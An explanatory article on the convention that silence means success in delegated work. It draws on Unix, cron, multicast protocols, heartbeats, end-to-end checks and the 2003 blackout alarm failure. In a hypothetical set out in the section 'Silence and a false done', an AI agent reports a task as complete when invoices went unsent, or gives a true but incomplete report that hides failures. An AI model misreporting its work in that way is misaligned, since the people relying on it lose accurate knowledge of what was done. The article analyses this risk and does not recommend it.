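# Silence as success and undetected failure in delegated tasks

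## What it means to treat silence as success

The silence-means-success rule is the convention that a delegated task counts as done unless someone reports a failure. People apply it to colleagues, suppliers and computers, often without having agreed on it. Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as files, databases and web services) to send 40 invoices overnight and to write if anything goes wrong. An empty inbox in the morning could mean that all 40 invoices went out. It could also mean that the agent stopped after the twelfth, that three invoices bounced and the agent never checked, or that it reported the trouble in full but the report went to the owner's spam folder.

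To delegate a task, here, is to hand it to a person or a machine and then stop watching. The owner then depends on a failure signal, which is any message, alarm or error code that shows the task has gone wrong. A silent failure is one where no usable signal reaches the person or system that delegated the task. An empty inbox is evidence of success only if a failure would probably have produced a message. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018), a study of how computers can exchange information by not sending messages, likewise states that silence can inform only where a message would have come under other circumstances.

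### Three reporting conventions

The owner could have asked the agent to report on every invoice, only on failures, or only on successes. Email senders have the same choice. Moore (2003), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Service Extension for Delivery Status Notifications (DSNs)*, set out a technical standard that lets a sender request notice of successful delivery, of failure, of both or of neither. A sender who makes no request is notified only of failures and, on some systems, of long delays. So if the invoices go by ordinary email, silence already means success for the delivery of each one, whatever the owner and the agent arranged.

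As Moore describes it, a mail server that accepts a message takes responsibility for either delivering it or notifying the sender that delivery failed. A sender who opts out of all notices gets the same silence, but the server is no longer obliged to report a failure.

| Convention | Invoice sent | Invoice not sent | Reporting broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report always | Message | Message | Silence |
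| Report only on failure | Silence | Message | Silence |
| Report only on success | Message | Silence | Silence |

The conventions differ most when the reporting breaks down. If the agent reports only failures, the owner will take the silence for success, whereas an owner who is told only of successes will take it for failure and check, which wastes some time but doesn't hide any failures. If the agent reports on every invoice, silence can only mean that something is wrong with the reporting or that the agent never reached that invoice.

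Reporting on success makes a missing message easy to overlook, because the owner has to notice that only 37 of 40 confirmations arrived. All three conventions also need a deadline (a timeout, in networking), since an empty inbox may mean only that the agent is still working.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, gives an example of the success convention. Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, had an agent arrange for a cleaner to collect his clothes. The agent set the time by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and messaged him when the job was done. If no message had come, he would have had a reason to check. Many other early users Goldman describes go through their agents' logs anyway.

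### Why people choose silence

If failures are rare, reporting only failures takes little communication. Goren and Moses describe this choice as shifting communication from the common case to the uncommon one, and the reduction can be large. In one of their problems, a group of databases must all commit a transaction or all abort it. With ten computers, of which two may crash, the best earlier method that used as few messages as possible took 14 rounds of communication in the common case, where every computer votes to commit and none crashes. Their method, which relies on silence, takes three rounds.

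Programs in Unix, the operating system that researchers at Bell Labs began in 1969, by custom print nothing when they have nothing surprising to report. *Basics of the Unix Philosophy* traces this "Rule of Silence" to the slow printing terminals of that year, on which every needless line wasted the user's time. The custom outlasted those terminals for two reasons. Unix users often feed one program's output into another, so a stray "finished successfully" would end up in the data. People's attention is also usually scarce, and they find an important line more easily when there are few unimportant ones around it. *The Rule of Silence*, from the Linux Information Project (LINFO), gives the second reason, that a well-behaved program treats its users' attention as valuable.

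Unix tradition pairs the rule of silence with a second rule, that a program which must fail should fail noisily and as soon as possible. Without the second rule, the first is dangerous, because a silent program may have failed. Early Unix did not always follow the second rule. In the first edition (1971), the program that printed files silently skipped any file it could not find.

Every Unix program also passes a number called its exit status to the program that started it, which the person at the screen does not see. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, part of the manual for the Bash command shell, 0 means success and any other number means failure. Success needs only one value, which leaves the other numbers to distinguish kinds of failure. Bash, for instance, uses 127 for a command it could not find and 126 for one that it found but could not run.

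So a Unix program that shows people no output still returns a number to the calling program every time, whether the work succeeded or not. This makes exit status a case of reporting always. Anyone who applies the Unix custom in a different setting, such as an overnight agent, also needs an equivalent status report after every run.

An exit status of 0 covers only what the programmer made it cover. A Bash script returns the exit status of the last command it ran. Unless its author has set it to stop at the first error, a script that tries to send 40 invoices and then writes a line to a log file returns 0 whenever the log write succeeds, even if none of the invoices were sent.

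Managers have long used a similar rule, called management by exception, in which staff handle ordinary cases themselves and bring only departures from plan to their superior. In 2018, Job Snijders proposed much the same for cron, the Unix program that runs jobs on a schedule, in a patch that let users receive mail only when a job failed. Cron could send so much mail to an administrator of many machines that some administrators threw all of it away. Snijders gave the example of a backup job that fails for weeks because of file permissions, which its owner discovers only when the files are gone. *CRONTAB(5)*, the manual page for the scheduler in FreeBSD, a Unix system, now lists the option as an attempt to cure "potentially copious volumes of mail". Snijders's argument for treating silence as success is a fair one, because people are more likely to read mail that reports only failures.

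### When a machine must inform its operator

How much work a machine does alone and how much its operator hears about that work are separate choices. The classic scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. The scale has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a machine that does everything.

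The upper levels of the scale differ mainly in when the computer informs the human. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it must then report what it did, at level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 it reports only if its own program determines that the human should know. Level 10 leaves the human out of the decision altogether. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The exact numbering matters little here, but the distinction between levels 7, 8 and 9 is useful.

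Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the invoices, these would be reading the customer records, working out who owes what, deciding which invoices to send and sending them. An owner might hand over all four completely and still require confirmation of each invoice, or might approve every invoice by hand and never learn whether it was sent.

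The instruction "Write if anything goes wrong" puts the invoice agent close to level 9. The owner has decided that the agent should report failures, but has left the agent to judge whether something has failed. This is awkward because an agent that has misunderstood the task may well misjudge whether it succeeded.

### How much an empty inbox shows

The owner's position can be quantified. Let f be the share of a large number of similar tasks that fail, d the chance that the owner hears of a failure when one has occurred, and a the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the owner hears of a failure when the task succeeded.

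A task can end in silence in two ways. It may have failed without the owner hearing, which happens in a share f(1 − d) of all tasks. Or it may have succeeded without a false alarm, which happens in a share (1 − f)(1 − a). The chance that a silent task has failed is the first share divided by the two together:

P(failure | silence) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a message that did not come. If d is 100%, the result is zero and silence proves success. Goren and Moses state the same thing as a rule of logic. If a reliable sender must send a message whenever a condition fails to hold, and the deadline passes without one, the receiver can infer that the condition holds. If the sender is unreliable, the receiver can infer only that the condition holds or that something has failed. The formula gives how likely each possibility is.

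A group of senders can restore certainty. If at most two computers can crash, and three would each have reported a problem, then silence from all three proves there was no problem. As *Fire!* (2021) restates the argument, at least one of the three must be working. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir. The proof depends on at most two failing, and an owner running three copies of one AI agent could not assume that, because all three could misread the same instruction in the same way and stay quiet.

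In practice d is rarely a single thing. For the owner to hear of a failure, four things must happen in a row:

1. **The agent, or the software around it, notices the failure.** Here the formal rule is stricter than ordinary practice. In Goren and Moses's formal version the sender must send a message unless it *knows* that all is well. The owner's agent has to write only if it knows that something went wrong. An agent unsure whether invoice 31 went out would have to write under the first rule and could stay silent under the second.

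2. **Something turns the failure into a report.** A user named Freundt, in *Sebastian Freundt changed bug 919687*, complained of a scheduled job that failed every time it ran and never produced a mail. The explanation, given in a comment on openSUSE's bug list, was that cron there sends mail when a job prints something and ignores the exit status. By Freundt's account another scheduler, fcron, mails on a non-zero exit status, and the cron of HP-UX, a commercial Unix, mails every time. An empty inbox therefore meant something different on each system, and Freundt had to read the source code to learn which meaning applied.

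3. **The report arrives.** FreeBSD's manual page gives as an example a job that tests the network connection every minute and sends mail only if the test fails. If the owner reads mail on another machine, that mail has to cross the connection that has just gone down. Under Moore's standard, a delivery notice that cannot itself be delivered must not set off another notice. The rule prevents endless loops of error messages, and it also means that nobody hears of a lost failure notice.

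4. **The owner reads it.** Snijders's administrators had let this link go when they discarded their mail.

Suppose that 10% of tasks fail, that there are no false alarms and that each of the four links works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Then d is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. About 1.9% of all tasks fail silently (0.10 × 0.19) and 90% succeed silently, so the chance that a silent task has failed is 0.019 / 0.919, or about 2%. Many owners would accept that risk for invoices, though perhaps not for medical results.

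If any one link stops working completely, for example because the agent's mail account expires, then d is zero. The chance that a silent task has failed is then 10%, the same as before the owner looked at the inbox, so silence no longer carries any information. The owner can't tell from one silent invoice that a link is broken, because working links also produce no message when an invoice succeeds.

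An owner who kept count over a whole batch could do better. With 40 invoices and a 10% failure rate, about four should fail, and if the links work, about three failure notices should arrive. The inbox would then be empty only about 3% of the time, so an owner who sees no notices should suspect a dead link. Few owners know their failure rate well enough to do this, and failures tend to come in clusters (an expired password stops every invoice at once), which makes the calculation less reliable. A more direct way to find a dead link is a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender and the channel still work.

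By themselves, false alarms only slightly raise the chance that a silent task has failed. If the owner receives a false alarm for one successful task in five, and nothing else changes, that chance rises from 2% to 2.5%. False alarms do more damage through the fourth link. If the owner gets tired of them and reads only half the messages, d falls to about 43%, and about 7% of the tasks that seem quiet have failed.

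The failure rate matters more, and it rises quickly with the length of a task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed in February 2026, said that a system 95% accurate on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If every step must be right and errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 steps only 36% of the time. With the same four links at 95%, about a quarter of its silent tasks would have failed. Anadkat's figures were an illustration, not a measurement, and agents can correct some of their own errors. Still, an owner who came to trust silence on short tasks has little reason to trust it as much on long ones.

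### Silence and a false "done"

Suppose the owner does find a message in the morning: "Done. The invoices are out." But three of the 40 invoices were never sent. A message that reports the task itself as done is a completion acknowledgement, and this one is wrong. When an AI agent claims that a task is complete but the state of the system shows that it is not, the claim is a false success.

A report that a task is done can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. For example, "I sent invoices to the customers with an address on file" may be true but doesn't mention the three customers who had no address. The owner sees no mention of a problem and concludes that there was none. The owner is still treating silence as success, and the conclusion feels safer than it would if no message had arrived.

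If 10% of tasks fail, and the agent writes "done" after every success and after one failure in five, then 0.02 / 0.92 of its "done" messages are false, again about 2%. The remedies differ, though. A better mail connection or a more attentive owner would raise d, but wouldn't help with a false "done", which the owner received on time and read. A heartbeat would show that the agent is running normally. Switching to reports on success, the usual protection against a dead channel, makes the owner rely more on "done" messages. To find the three missing invoices, the owner has to check something other than the agent's message, such as the outgoing mail or the customers' records.

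## Acknowledgements and heartbeats in computer networks

A network splits data into packets, small blocks that travel separately. Any packet can be lost, often because a machine along the route has no room left to store it. According to *A Reliable Multicast Framework for Light-weight Sessions*, every reliable protocol (a set of rules by which computers exchange data) must make one of the parties responsible for detecting losses.

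If the sender is responsible for detecting lost packets, the receiver returns an acknowledgement for each packet, which confirms only that the packet arrived. The sender starts a timer when it transmits a packet and resends the packet if no acknowledgement arrives before the timer expires. TCP, the protocol that carries most email, works this way. If the receiver is responsible, the sender numbers its packets and the receiver sends a negative acknowledgement when a number is missing. Otherwise the receiver sends nothing, and the sender treats its silence as success.

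### Why confirmations swamp a sender

With one receiver, both methods add little traffic. The amount differs in multicast, where one sender transmits the same packets to many receivers at once, for example to distribute stock prices. The network copies the packets on the way out, so the sender transmits no more for 10,000 receivers than for ten. But the network doesn't merge the acknowledgements on the way back, and engineers call the resulting flood "ACK implosion".

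*A Comparison of Known Classes of Reliable Multicast Protocols* (Levine and Garcia-Luna-Aceves, 1996) gives formulas from which the number of acknowledgements a sender must process can be calculated. In its model, each of N receivers misses a transmission with probability p, independently of the others. The sender repeats a packet to the whole group until everyone has it, and receivers acknowledge every copy they receive. If a packet needs M transmissions on average, the sender must process an average of N × M × (1 − p) acknowledgements for it.

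With 10,000 receivers and a loss rate p of 1%, about 100 receivers miss the first transmission, so a second is almost certainly needed. On average, one receiver misses both, and a third transmission is needed about 63% of the time. The average number of transmissions, M, is therefore about 2.6, and the sender receives about 26,000 acknowledgements per packet. If receivers reported only losses, each would send an average of p / (1 − p) negative acknowledgements per packet, or about 101 for the whole group.

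Pingali and colleagues, who made the first comparison of this kind, found that a sender's maximum transmission rate falls as receivers are added if every receiver confirms, but does not depend on the number of receivers if they report only losses and losses are negligibly rare. Levine and Garcia-Luna-Aceves extend this work. Both analyses count processing time at the computers and ignore network capacity. Levine and Garcia-Luna-Aceves also assume that no acknowledgement is lost, which makes the mathematics manageable but excludes cases in which the sender misinterprets silence because an acknowledgement was lost.

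A single report of a lost packet is enough to make the sender repeat it, so additional reports are redundant. *PGM Reliable Transport Protocol Specification* (Speakman, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2001) defines an experimental multicast protocol in which each receiver waits for a random time before reporting a loss. If another receiver's report gets through first, the network announces this to the group, and the remaining receivers withhold theirs. Usually only one report per lost packet reaches the source.

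When receivers report only losses, the sender also can't tell when it is safe to delete a packet from memory. Suppose a sender can store 100 packets. One receiver misses packet 1, and its negative acknowledgement is lost too. The sender transmits packets 2 to 100, then deletes packet 1 to make room for packet 101 because it has received no report of a loss. When the receiver requests packet 1 again, the sender no longer has a copy. Levine and Garcia-Luna-Aceves use an example of this form to prove that a protocol with only negative acknowledgements can get stuck for any finite amount of sender memory.

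Their preferred solution is a tree. Receivers form small groups, each with a leader that collects its members' acknowledgements and keeps each packet until they have all confirmed it. With groups of ten, no machine collects acknowledgements from more than ten others, however many receivers there are. A leader confirms a packet to its own leader as soon as the packet arrives, without waiting for its members. So an acknowledgement to the source means that another machine has taken over delivery, as a mail server does when it accepts a message, and some receivers may still not have the packet.

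### The lost last packet

Suppose a sender transmits packets 1 to 10 and then pauses. If the network loses packet 7, packet 8 arrives after packet 6 and the receiver can detect the gap. Packets sometimes arrive out of order without being lost, so Speakman and colleagues suggest waiting for two higher-numbered packets before assuming a loss. Here the receiver would request packet 7 once it had packets 8 and 9.

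If the network loses packet 10, the receiver has packets 1 to 9 in order. It cannot tell that a tenth packet existed, so it reports nothing, and the sender takes the silence for success. Losing packet 9 is also a problem under the two-packet rule, because only one higher-numbered packet follows it.

PGM addresses this by having the source regularly send a control message that includes the number of the newest packet. A receiver that has every packet up to 9 and learns that the newest is 10 can ask for the missing one. When there is no data to send, these messages act as heartbeats. The source sends the first one a set minimum interval after the last packet, and the interval then doubles each time up to a maximum. With a minimum of one second, heartbeats would go out 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after packet 10. Receivers can therefore detect a recent loss quickly, and the heartbeats add little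 traffic during a long pause.

Negative acknowledgements can also be lost, and PGM depends on them for all its reliability. A receiver therefore repeats each one until the next PGM machine on the route confirms it, and that machine does the same with the one after it, back to the source. Confirming only reports of failure, and not successes, is sensible because failures are rare and losing a report of one does the most damage.

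PGM guarantees that a receiver either gets every packet or can detect that it has lost one for good. The source has no such guarantee, because PGM keeps no list of who is in the group. The source gets the same silence whether 10,000 receivers have every packet or none are listening. Speakman and colleagues therefore exclude applications that need confirmed delivery to a known set of recipients.

*NACK-Oriented Reliable Multicast (NORM) Transport Protocol* (Adamson, Bormann and colleagues, 2009) describes a later protocol that offers a way around that limit. When the sender runs out of data, it transmits a "flush" command marking the point it has reached. Each receiver checks whether it has everything up to that point, and only receivers with gaps respond, by asking for repairs. If the sender gets a request, it makes the repair and starts the flush again.

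By default the sender repeats the command 20 times. If half of all packets were lost, independently of one another, a receiver would miss all 20 about once in a million times, but a cut cable would stop them all. A receiver that has heard nothing from the sender for long enough also asks for repairs unprompted, though only if it already knows that something is missing.

The sender can also attach a list of receivers that must confirm explicitly, and cross each one off when it answers. A company distributing a price list to 10,000 shops could ask for confirmation from its 12 regional warehouses and treat silence from everyone else as success.

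### Heartbeats and timeouts

Unlike PGM's heartbeats, plain heartbeats carry no information about the data. A machine sends them while it is working, and whoever monitors it treats a long enough silence as failure rather than success.

It is hard to know how long to wait before treating silence as failure. A machine may be silent because it has crashed, is overloaded, or has been cut off by a broken link. If the network sets no upper limit on delays, no timeout can distinguish these cases, because a reply could always arrive just after the deadline. If a backup computer takes over a night's invoicing from a machine that was only slow, both may send the invoices.

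A failure detector is the part of a computer system that determines which machines have crashed. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) describes detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. According to an earlier version of the paper, completeness requires that the detector eventually suspect every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still running. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. A longer timeout improves accuracy but delays the detection of real crashes.

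Chandra and Toueg's main result is that a failure detector can be useful without being reliable. They studied consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value, such as which of them is in charge. No method can guarantee consensus if delays have no limit and computers may crash. Chandra and Toueg proved that adding a failure detector, even one that makes infinitely many mistakes, makes consensus possible, although with some detectors a majority of the computers must keep working. The majority requirement helps because any two majorities share at least one member, so a false suspicion can force another round of voting but can't produce conflicting decisions.

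The rate of false suspicions depends on how many heartbeats a machine may miss. Suppose a machine sends one heartbeat every second, the network loses each independently with probability 1%, and the monitor suspects a crash after three losses in a row. The chance that three given heartbeats are all lost is 0.01³, or one in a million. But a new run of three can begin every second, so the monitor wrongly suspects a healthy machine about every 12 days.

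| Missed heartbeats before suspicion | Chance for one particular run | Average time to a false suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 12 days |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.2 years |

An operator with 1,000 such machines would see a false suspicion about every 17 minutes at three misses, and about one a day at four. That reduction seems worth the extra second of delay, but it depends on losses being independent. They often aren't, because a congested link drops many packets in succession. If each loss made the next heartbeat 50% likely to be lost too, the chance of losing a particular three would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the chance with independent losses.

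### Why confirmations never end

A sender might try to make certain that a message arrived by asking the receiver to confirm it, then confirming the confirmation. The two generals problem shows why this exchange never ends. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A can't safely attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B can't safely attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, because if it didn't, A won't attack. A then confirms the confirmation, but can't safely attack without knowing that this latest message arrived.

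A more elaborate exchange of messages doesn't help. Suppose a plan with a fixed number of messages guaranteed that the generals always acted alike, and that both attacked if every message arrived. The general who sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if that message is lost, so the plan works without it. The same reasoning applies to the next-to-last message, and so on until none are left. The generals would then attack without exchanging any messages, which is impossible because they need at least one to agree on dawn.

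The proof rules out a guarantee of acting together, but a sender can still get a job done if it can keep trying and doing the job twice does no harm. Suppose a billing program asks a payment server to charge a customer $200 and gets no reply. Either the request was lost and the customer has not been charged, or the charge went through and the reply was lost. The firm may go unpaid if the program gives up, but the customer may pay twice if it tries again.

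Engineers usually solve this by giving each request a unique number and resending it with the same number until the server replies. The server records the numbers it has processed. If a number arrives again, the server returns the earlier result without charging again. It must save the number and the charge in a single step, because a crash between the two would bring the problem back. Some requests are safe to repeat without a number. Repeating "set the balance due to $200" leaves the balance at $200, whereas repeating "add $200 to the balance due" increases it each time.

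The network can't remove such duplicates by itself. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) points out that the network treats a program's second attempt as a new message. In the paper's example, a person gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again. Only the software that handles logins could recognise the second attempt as a duplicate.

### Checking the result where it is needed

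Saltzer and colleagues treat duplicates as one case of a wider principle, the end-to-end argument. Some functions need knowledge that only the programs at the two ends of a connection have, so the network between them cannot provide those functions completely. In their main example, computer A reads a file from its disk and sends it over the network in packets, and computer B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk.

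The copy can go wrong in five ways:

- A's disk may return bad data.
- Software on either machine may make a mistake while copying.
- A processor or its memory may have a momentary fault.
- The network may lose, change or duplicate packets.
- Either machine may crash partway through.

Saltzer and colleagues propose an end-to-end check instead of trying to make each step reliable, which would require, among other things, error-free programs, some of them written by other people. A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents that almost certainly changes if they do. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer is complete; otherwise A starts again.

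Two details make this check strong. First, B reads the file from the disk, where its users will need it, rather than from the memory in which it arrived, so the check covers the final write. Second, B returns a checksum for A to compare, not just the word "done". If A has not sent the original checksum along with the file, B is very unlikely to produce the right number from a damaged copy. If B's answer is lost, A can safely repeat the transfer, because writing the same file twice has the same result as writing it once.

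Files were damaged for lack of such a check on a network at M.I.T. that consisted of several local networks joined by gateways. The network verified a checksum on every packet as it travelled between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. Programmers assumed that the checksum made the whole path reliable. Then one gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million. A file of 50,000 bytes would have had roughly a 5% chance of damage on each pass, and about 40% over ten passes. The source files of an operating system went through that gateway repeatedly, and their owners ended up comparing damaged files by hand with old printed listings.

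Reliability inside the network is still useful because it speeds up transfers. If a network drops one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives whole 37% of the time, but a file of 1,000 packets does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. Repairing individual packets avoids resending the entire file many times. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that designers should decide how much reliability to build into the network by weighing the work it takes against the retries it saves, since the final check is necessary either way.

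The same argument applies to acknowledgements. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a message to the sender whenever it delivered a packet of data to the target computer. This helped to control congestion but was of little use to applications, because it confirmed only delivery, and much can go wrong before the other side acts on a request. Applications need a completion acknowledgement, which Saltzer and colleagues put as "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the target application can send one.

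File transfer is an easy case because success is exactly defined as the two copies being identical. Even then, a checksum would pass a perfect copy of the wrong file. For the 40 invoices, a program could check the outgoing mail to confirm that 40 messages were sent, but someone would have to define a correct invoice before any program could test for one.

### When the heartbeat is healthy and the service is not

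Heartbeats and failure detectors suit machines that either work or stop, but many faults in large systems are partial. Huang and colleagues call these faults gray failure in a paper about Microsoft's cloud service Azure. *Gray failure* (2017), a review of that paper, lists severe slowdowns, random packet loss, unreliable disk access and memory shortage among the examples.

A machine in this condition can keep sending heartbeats. The program that sends them is often small and needs neither the disk nor much memory, so it may run normally while every customer request on the machine hangs. Monitoring can also miss a failure because it is in the wrong place. In an example from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), test requests from inside a data centre show a service working perfectly, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall.

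In *Gray Failure*, a talk on experience with Azure, Li and Huang (2024) attribute the major breakdowns in cloud systems mostly to faults of this sort rather than to clean crashes. Clouds have plenty of spare machines, but a spare is useful only once something has detected that the original has failed. Li and Huang identify the central feature of these faults as "differential observability", meaning that the applications using a system may suffer from a problem that its failure detectors don't register.

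More frequent heartbeats would not close that gap, because the heartbeats are already arriving. A monitor can instead run a scheduled end-to-end check, sending a realistic request along the path that users take and checking the answer. This will still miss faults that affect only some users or some kinds of request. Huang has presented Panorama, a system that analyses a program's code and converts its ordinary components into observers of the components they deal with. If one part of a service keeps waiting in vain for another, Panorama treats this as evidence of a fault, whatever the heartbeat shows. The method relies on real traffic, so it gathers little evidence about components that the others seldom use.

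## Warnings that stopped without notice: the 2003 blackout and GitLab's backups

Operators in an electricity control room are responsible for far more switches, voltages and power flows than they can watch at once, so a program called an alarm processor checks the measurements for them. It raises an alarm if, for example, a power line disconnects or a voltage leaves its permitted range. If no alarm comes, the operators assume the equipment is working.

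On 14 August 2003 the alarm processor at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, and the company's operators did not realise for nearly an hour and a half. In that time three major power lines failed. The blackout that followed affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the *Interim Report* (2003) of the US and Canadian governments' joint task force. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

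### An afternoon without alarms

The times below come from *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, and *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's reliability standards. All the lines in the table operated at 345 kilovolts (kV). A line "trips" when its protective equipment disconnects it.

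| Time | What happened | What reached FirstEnergy's operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm processor stalls | No further alarms |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | A call from a neighbouring utility at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm processor fails and a backup takes over | Nothing (computer staff get an automatic page) |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Slow screens |
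| 15:05 | The Chamberlin–Harding line touches a tree and trips for good | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server | Nothing |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips for good | Calls from power plants and the regional coordinator, from 15:35 |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips for good | Another call from the neighbouring utility at 15:45 |
| 16:05 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line trips and the blackout starts to spread | A warning of the overload at 15:56 |

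The processor stalled while handling one alarm, and new data accumulated until its memory overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements, so the operators could have found the tripped lines by searching the displays by hand, but they had no reason to search because they didn't know the alarms had failed.

Other signs of trouble were easy to miss. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Several chart recorders kept feeding paper, but their pens stayed at the last reading and drew flat lines, which could be mistaken for readings from a steady grid. Investigators found no evidence that anyone noticed. Many other control rooms had a map board, a wall display of the major lines and plants, but FirstEnergy's did not.

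### Why the operators dismissed the telephone warnings

American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, owned one end of the Star–South Canton line and saw it trip at 14:27. When AEP called, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm and said they had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming the trip from equipment at the site. The operator answered that there was no problem because the screen showed no trouble or alarms. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its correct readings as a "fluke".

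The operators' reasoning makes some sense if they were sure of their alarms. Suppose an operator judges from the call alone that the odds are 20 to 1 that the line tripped, and believes that the alarm processor misses only 1% of trips. If no alarm sounds, the odds become 5 to 1 against a trip. But if the operator allows a 10% chance that the processor has stopped working, about 11% of trips would produce no alarm, and the odds would still be about 2 to 1 that the line tripped.

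These figures are invented, and 10% would be high for an ordinary day. But FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed several times before, though never by locking up completely. AEP's call also gave the operators a simple way to test the program. If the line had tripped, a working program should have recorded it, so either AEP was wrong or the program had failed. Checking the position of the switches would have helped the operators settle which. According to the task force, FirstEnergy's operator did so only after AEP reported that the line had tripped for good.

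The warnings were also scattered among different operators, who kept separate handwritten logs and rarely told each other what they had heard. One of them worked across the hall. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes to report voltage spikes. By then FirstEnergy's operators suspected something was wrong, but thought it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew correctly reported that a line had hit a tree, but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line they named, so the report looked false.

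### A restart that left the alarms dead

When the main server failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved its programs to the backup server. This is a good defence against a broken computer, but here the system moved the alarm processor while it was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

Each server failure sent a page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who began restarting the main server. They knew everything on it had stopped, but not that the alarms had failed 40 minutes earlier for a separate reason. After the restart, diagnostics showed that the computer and all its expected programs were running, so the staff concluded they had fixed the problem.

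The diagnostics correctly showed that the program was running, but a program can run without doing its job. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* reports that investigators later found that two parts of the software had written to the same data at the same moment and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The restart did not clear the fault, which the staff could have discovered by triggering a test alarm or asking the operators whether any alarms were coming in. NERC concluded that full testing would have exposed the failure as early as 15:08.

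The computer staff also did not tell the operators about the server failures, and FirstEnergy had no formal procedure requiring them to. The first recorded sign that an operator understood the problem came at 15:42, when one called the computer staff and said, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* dates the discovery to a minute earlier, when the control room lights flickered. The two groups then discussed restarting the entire control system but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. A full restart early the next morning fixed the fault.

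Engineers needed about eight weeks to find the error, and could reproduce it only by adding delays to the software. Mike Unum of GE Energy, which made the system, told The Register that the system had run for over three million hours without this failure and that more testing might not have caught the error. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed developers for ignoring research on how to build robust software. Whoever is right, a utility can't assume that such a system is free of errors, so it needs a way to notice when the alarms stop.

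### What 90 minutes of silence showed

FirstEnergy had no such check. NERC found that no periodic diagnostic tested the alarm processor, and that the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting that it had failed. (The 15:42 call came 88 minutes after the last alarm, slightly less than NERC's figure.) According to NERC, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time on a typical day.

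The absence of those routine alarms was itself evidence of failure, and a short calculation shows how strong it was. Suppose that alarms arrive independently, at an average rate of λ per hour. Divide a period of T hours into n very short intervals, each with a chance λT/n of containing an alarm. The chance that every interval is empty is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter:

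P(no alarms in T hours | processor working) = e^(−λT)

The table uses three illustrative values of λ. At 40 alarms an hour, 60 would arrive in 90 minutes, which fits NERC's "scores".

| Length of silence | λ = 40 per hour | λ = 4 per hour | λ = 0.4 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.13% | 51% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 500 million | 14% | 82% |
| 90 minutes | practically zero | 0.25% | 55% |

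To judge whether the processor is dead, an operator must also consider how often processors die. Suppose the chance that it has just died is 1 in 10,000. If alarms normally arrive at 40 an hour, then by Bayes' theorem, 10 minutes of silence raises that chance to about 7%, and 20 minutes to about 98%.

FirstEnergy could have automated this reasoning. A simple program could sound a buzzer when the time since the last alarm passed a threshold that a working processor would exceed after only one alarm in a million. At λ = 40 alarms an hour, the threshold is ln(1,000,000)/40 hours, or about 21 minutes, and the buzzer would sound falsely about once every three years. On 14 August it would have sounded at about 14:35, half an hour before the Chamberlin–Harding line tripped.

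Real alarms come in bursts, and the rate probably falls at night, so a utility would do better to set the limit from the gaps between alarms in its own logs. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, since even at four alarms an hour a 90-minute silence would be rare. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute made the same point when he told The Register that a system behaving "abnormally well" should probably arouse suspicion.

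The table also shows that a failed processor takes longer to notice when unnecessary alarms are removed. At 0.4 alarms an hour, any given 90 minutes of a normal day will more likely than not pass without an alarm. A control room that quiet would need test alarms to detect a failure promptly.

### The other causes of the blackout

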